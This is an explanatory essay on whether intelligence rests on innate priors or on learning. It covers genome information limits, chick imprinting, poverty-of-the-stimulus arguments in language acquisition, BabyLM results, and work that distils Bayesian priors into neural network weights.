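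Grimmer also shows that, under assumptions that include asexual reproduction and continuously varying genes, a lineage evolves towards higher fitness much as gradient methods train a network. Simulating such evolution would then take little compute. The paper gives derivations but does not complete a contest between the two designs. It is also less neutral than its title suggests. Grimmer admits that the network's architecture stays fixed. The outcome would also depend on how genes encode weights. If every weight had its own gene, innate knowledge would need no extra storage, which would favour nativism in a way that real genomes do not.

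### Words heard and information kept

Grimmer estimates how much language human evolution has had to work with. If people have talked for 100,000 years, and one person in each generation of a family line hears 20,000 words a day, the line as a whole has heard:

100,000 × 365 × 20,000 = 730 billion words

GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and newer models learn from trillions. Grimmer calls it a remarkable coincidence that language models began to succeed when their data reached this evolutionary scale.

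The multiplication is right, but the comparison with training a language model is misleading, because training adjusts the model's weights in response to the text itself, whereas nothing a person hears is written into the genes they pass on. If a generation lasts 25 years, each person in the line hears about 180 million words, but selection responds only to how many children that person has. In an asexual population where half of each generation dies before breeding, selection can supply about one bit of information per generation, or 4,000 bits in 100,000 years. Sexual reproduction can raise this rate considerably, but not nearly enough to record what people heard. At ten bits a word, 730 billion words come to 7.3 trillion bits, more than a thousand times what the human genome can hold.

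Some of the missing information may be in languages themselves. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes earlier Bayesian models in which each generation learns a language from the one before. After enough generations, the languages in these models reflect only the learners' prior, whatever the original language was. If real languages have changed in this way, children may find grammar easy partly because it has come to fit what they learn readily.

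### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it can carry at most 2 bits, and the genome can carry at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and, on a common estimate, 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. It takes about 36 bits to pick out one neuron from 86 billion. A list that gave the target of every synapse would therefore need:

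100 trillion × 36 bits = 3,600 trillion bits

A complete list of the connections in a human brain would take 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also carries the instructions for building the body. Even a single bit per synapse would take about 17,000 times that capacity. A chicken's genome is only about a third as long as a human's, and its brain, with a couple of hundred million neurons, also has far too many connections to list. A roundworm has only 302 neurons and several thousand connections, so a complete list would take up a tiny part of its genome.

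*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) concludes that heredity cannot fully specify a complex nervous system. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses this argument to criticise purely data-driven AI, though an empiricist might draw nearly the opposite lesson from it. Many animals are highly capable soon after birth, so their genes must contain short rules for building useful circuits. On Zador's reading, this genomic bottleneck forces evolution to keep rules that work in general and drop accidental details.

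Researchers have imitated this with neural networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a method in which a small "genomic" network generates the weights of a larger one, and a variant in which it generates a range of likely values for each weight. For example, two layers of 1,000 neurons can have a million connections between them. If each neuron in a layer is identified by a ten-digit binary number, a small network could take the numbers of any two neurons as input and output the weight between them. With 50 units in its middle layer, this network would need only 1,101 parameters, about 900 times fewer than the number of weights it generates. It couldn't produce every possible pattern of weights, but it could produce many regular ones.

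The compressed networks keep some of their ability before any further learning, and the compression also helps them generalise. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared generated weights with directly learned ones as a network's task became harder. The directly learned weights became much more complex in the network's most recently added parts, while the generated weights stayed simple throughout. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) explores another approach, in which genes could specify compact learning rules instead of weights.

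A small genome therefore doesn't rule out strong or specific biases. A crude picture of a face, 16 by 16 black or white squares, takes 256 bits, and the human genome would have room for 23 million of them, though the circuit that uses the picture would also need some space. Making a bias stronger takes hardly any extra room, since the same 256 bits could serve for a preference that fades in an hour or one that lasts for life. The genome has plenty of room for a preference for a head on a neck, but it can't hold a great deal of detail that follows no rule, such as everything a chick will know about its mother by the end of its first week.

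### Innate steering and learned content

With so little room, evolution might work best by specifying a few small circuits carefully and leaving the large ones to learning. Steven Byrnes, who suggested that a fixed tracking system could explain the chicks' behaviour in the swapping world, proposes a similar division for the whole brain. In his account, the cortex and regions like it learn from scratch, so their outputs are useless at first. Genes supply their learning rules and general layout, but not their content. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits that crudely detect a few important things and trigger innate reactions. These circuits also send the rewards and other signals that steer what the large regions learn.

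Birds have no layered cortex, but the IMM, which stores the imprinting memory, lies in the part of their forebrain that corresponds to it. Byrnes's proposal would then explain imprinting like this:

1. An innate circuit, perhaps in the midbrain or the hypothalamus, responds to large, moving or head-like things.
2. It turns the chick towards such a thing and makes closeness to it rewarding.
3. Meanwhile, the IMM learns what the thing looks like from every side.
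4. Eventually the chick approaches whatever the IMM recognises, even from an angle that would not set off the innate circuit.

The innate circuit only has to be right often enough to give the IMM good examples, and it can do that without encoding what a hen looks like. This supports the two-process account of imprinting, because a crude detector is easier to encode in the genome than a detailed memory. The detector also supplies the standard of success that Hinton and Nowlan's learners needed. The anatomy fits this account reasonably well. Chicks without an IMM still develop the preference for a stuffed fowl, and part of the hypothalamus becomes active when chicks first see moving dots that suggest an animal.

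This evidence supports two systems, but it doesn't show that the learning one starts from scratch. The IMM could already have biases at hatching. Retinal waves may have organised the visual regions that feed it, in which case learning has shaped those regions before the chick sees anything. Chicks will also imprint on a plain red box, so the innate circuit must respond to almost anything conspicuous, and head detection can't be the only signal that starts the learning.

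A more general worry is that the proposal can explain almost any result. If chicks learn something, the learning can be attributed to the cortex-like regions, and if they fail to learn it, as in the swapping world, the failure can be attributed to an innate circuit. The proposal would be more convincing if it made a prediction that could easily prove wrong. For example, silencing the right innate circuit before a chick first sees light should remove its preference for heads and also make it imprint poorly on a box, since the steering signal would be missing. Normal imprinting in such a chick would count against this version of the idea.

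### Language and the poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument for an innate prior in humans concerns grammar. The argument, as set out in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026), is that children hear a limited and often ambiguous sample of language. Many different grammars fit that sample, yet children reliably settle on the same one. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky conclude that children must have innate biases specific to language.

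Most of this is the problem of induction again, and an empiricist can agree that children need some bias. The dispute is over whether the bias has to be about language. English questions are the standard example. A child who hears "The man will leave" and "Will the man leave?" might decide that a question moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or that it moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "The man who did read the book will leave". The first gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?", which is not English. Fewer than one in a thousand sentences that adults say to children can distinguish the two rules, but children come to follow the right one between the ages of three and five.

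Researchers can use neural networks to test whether a learner without innate grammar could manage this. Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). The BabyLM challenge invites researchers to train the best network they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. In 2026 it added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

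The BabyLM challenge originally let teams train their networks on the same text as many times as they liked, which no child can do. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new limit of a billion words in total, counting repeats. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text, for example from easy to hard, but new architectures and training objectives worked better.

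*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares networks trained on small amounts of text. A common test gives a network pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. The best network did so for 81 per cent of the pairs after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, so the gap looks small.

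It is much larger for the patterns at the centre of the argument. Yang and colleagues trained networks on text like the language children encounter, after removing sentences that directly demonstrate the right rule. They tested the networks on questions and three other patterns. "Islands" are phrases that a question word can't be moved out of, as in the ungrammatical "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" "Binding" governs whom a word like "herself" refers to, and the third pattern rules out "Who do you wanna laugh?" Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

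| Pattern | 10 million words | 50 million words | GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| islands | 68% | 72% | 95% |
| questions | 56% | 54% | 79% |
| binding | 53% | 65% | 78% |
| "wanna" | 78% | 85% | 44% |

All the scores in the first two columns are significantly above chance, and Yang and colleagues see them as evidence against the claim that only innate syntax could lead a learner to such rules. For islands and "wanna" that seems fair. But a network that gets 54 per cent of questions right has not learned how English forms them, and five times as much text did not help. (GPT-2 probably did badly on "wanna" because the word is rare in writing.)

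Yang and colleagues then gave some of the networks extra biases. One group trained on nested brackets before English, another had attention that followed the grammatical structure of each sentence, and a third began with a short memory that gradually lengthened. These biases improved the networks' grammar in general, but did not consistently improve their results on the four patterns. Children may have a different bias from these, or they may learn from things that aren't in text, such as what a speaker is looking at.

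### Distilling a prior into starting weights

Another approach is to use meta-learning to give a network a prior that is known to work. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They took their prior from the Bayesian learner that Yang and Piantadosi describe in *One model for the learning of language*. The learner favours languages with short definitions, such as "one or more copies of AB" (AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on).

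McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of such artificial languages from this prior. For each one, they trained a copy of their network on a few strings, tested it on others, and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. They report in a 2023 preprint that the network then learned 56 artificial languages it had not been trained on from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many.

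They also trained it on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children. Performance was measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, where lower is better. The distilled prior reduced perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67. For a smaller network trained on 1/32 of the text, it reduced perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. A prior should matter most when data are scarce, although the pattern was less consistent across other network sizes. The prior also improved the network's handling of long chains of phrases like "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

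Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that the network has a prior. A prior assigns a probability to every hypothesis, whereas the network's initial weights are a single starting point for learning. They also found that the network's success depended on stopping after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. With longer training, it fitted the examples more closely but did worse on new strings, a form of overfitting that a Bayesian learner would normally resist.

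In one of the artificial languages, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the network had a perfect score on the usual test, which covers only the 25 most common strings. But when a string had more than 38 As, the network put the end in the wrong place, and the error grew with length. The Bayesian learner had learned the rule and could apply it to strings of any length.

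This is a useful inductive bias, though Well and colleagues are right that it is not the Bayesian prior that McCoy and Griffiths started from. The longest of those 1,000 examples had 16 As, and the network handled more than twice that many. After ten examples with at most four As, it still got the ending right for up to 51 As. The dependence on early stopping is not obviously a flaw in a model of an animal, since a chick's readiness to imprint also fades before it has seen very much.

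Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, offer a different explanation of what the outer loop transfers. They found that meta-training on one well-chosen artificial language could help a network as much as meta-training on 5,000. The benefit depended on whether the language encouraged the network to develop a useful mechanism, such as a counter. Evolution might similarly supply a few useful components rather than a preference ranking over all possible grammars. McCoy and Griffiths do not claim that people got their biases by meta-learning, or that brains store them as starting weights.

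### What language models leave open

Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, a large language model, scored over 90 per cent on every part of their test, so a network can learn the tested patterns from text without a built-in grammar. This refutes the claim that no general learner could do so. However, the poverty of the stimulus argument is about what a learner can do with a child's experience, and GPT-5.4 had vastly more.

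Bazin and colleagues conclude that their results with small networks neither refute the argument nor show that language-specific biases are necessary. A network that fails after training on 50 million words may fail because it lacks innate grammar, or equally because it lacks a more general bias, a body, or conversation.

Grimmer suggests changing the BabyLM challenge to make it a better test. Entrants could use as much language as they liked in the outer loop, but within each simulated lifetime the network would get only as much as a child gets, in a language it had not been trained on before. McCoy and Griffiths's experiment is a small step in this direction, although they designed the languages in their outer loop themselves. A fair contest would also have to limit how much information passes from one lifetime to the next, because a network that inherits all its weights could carry over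 whole dictionaries, which would not fit in any genome.
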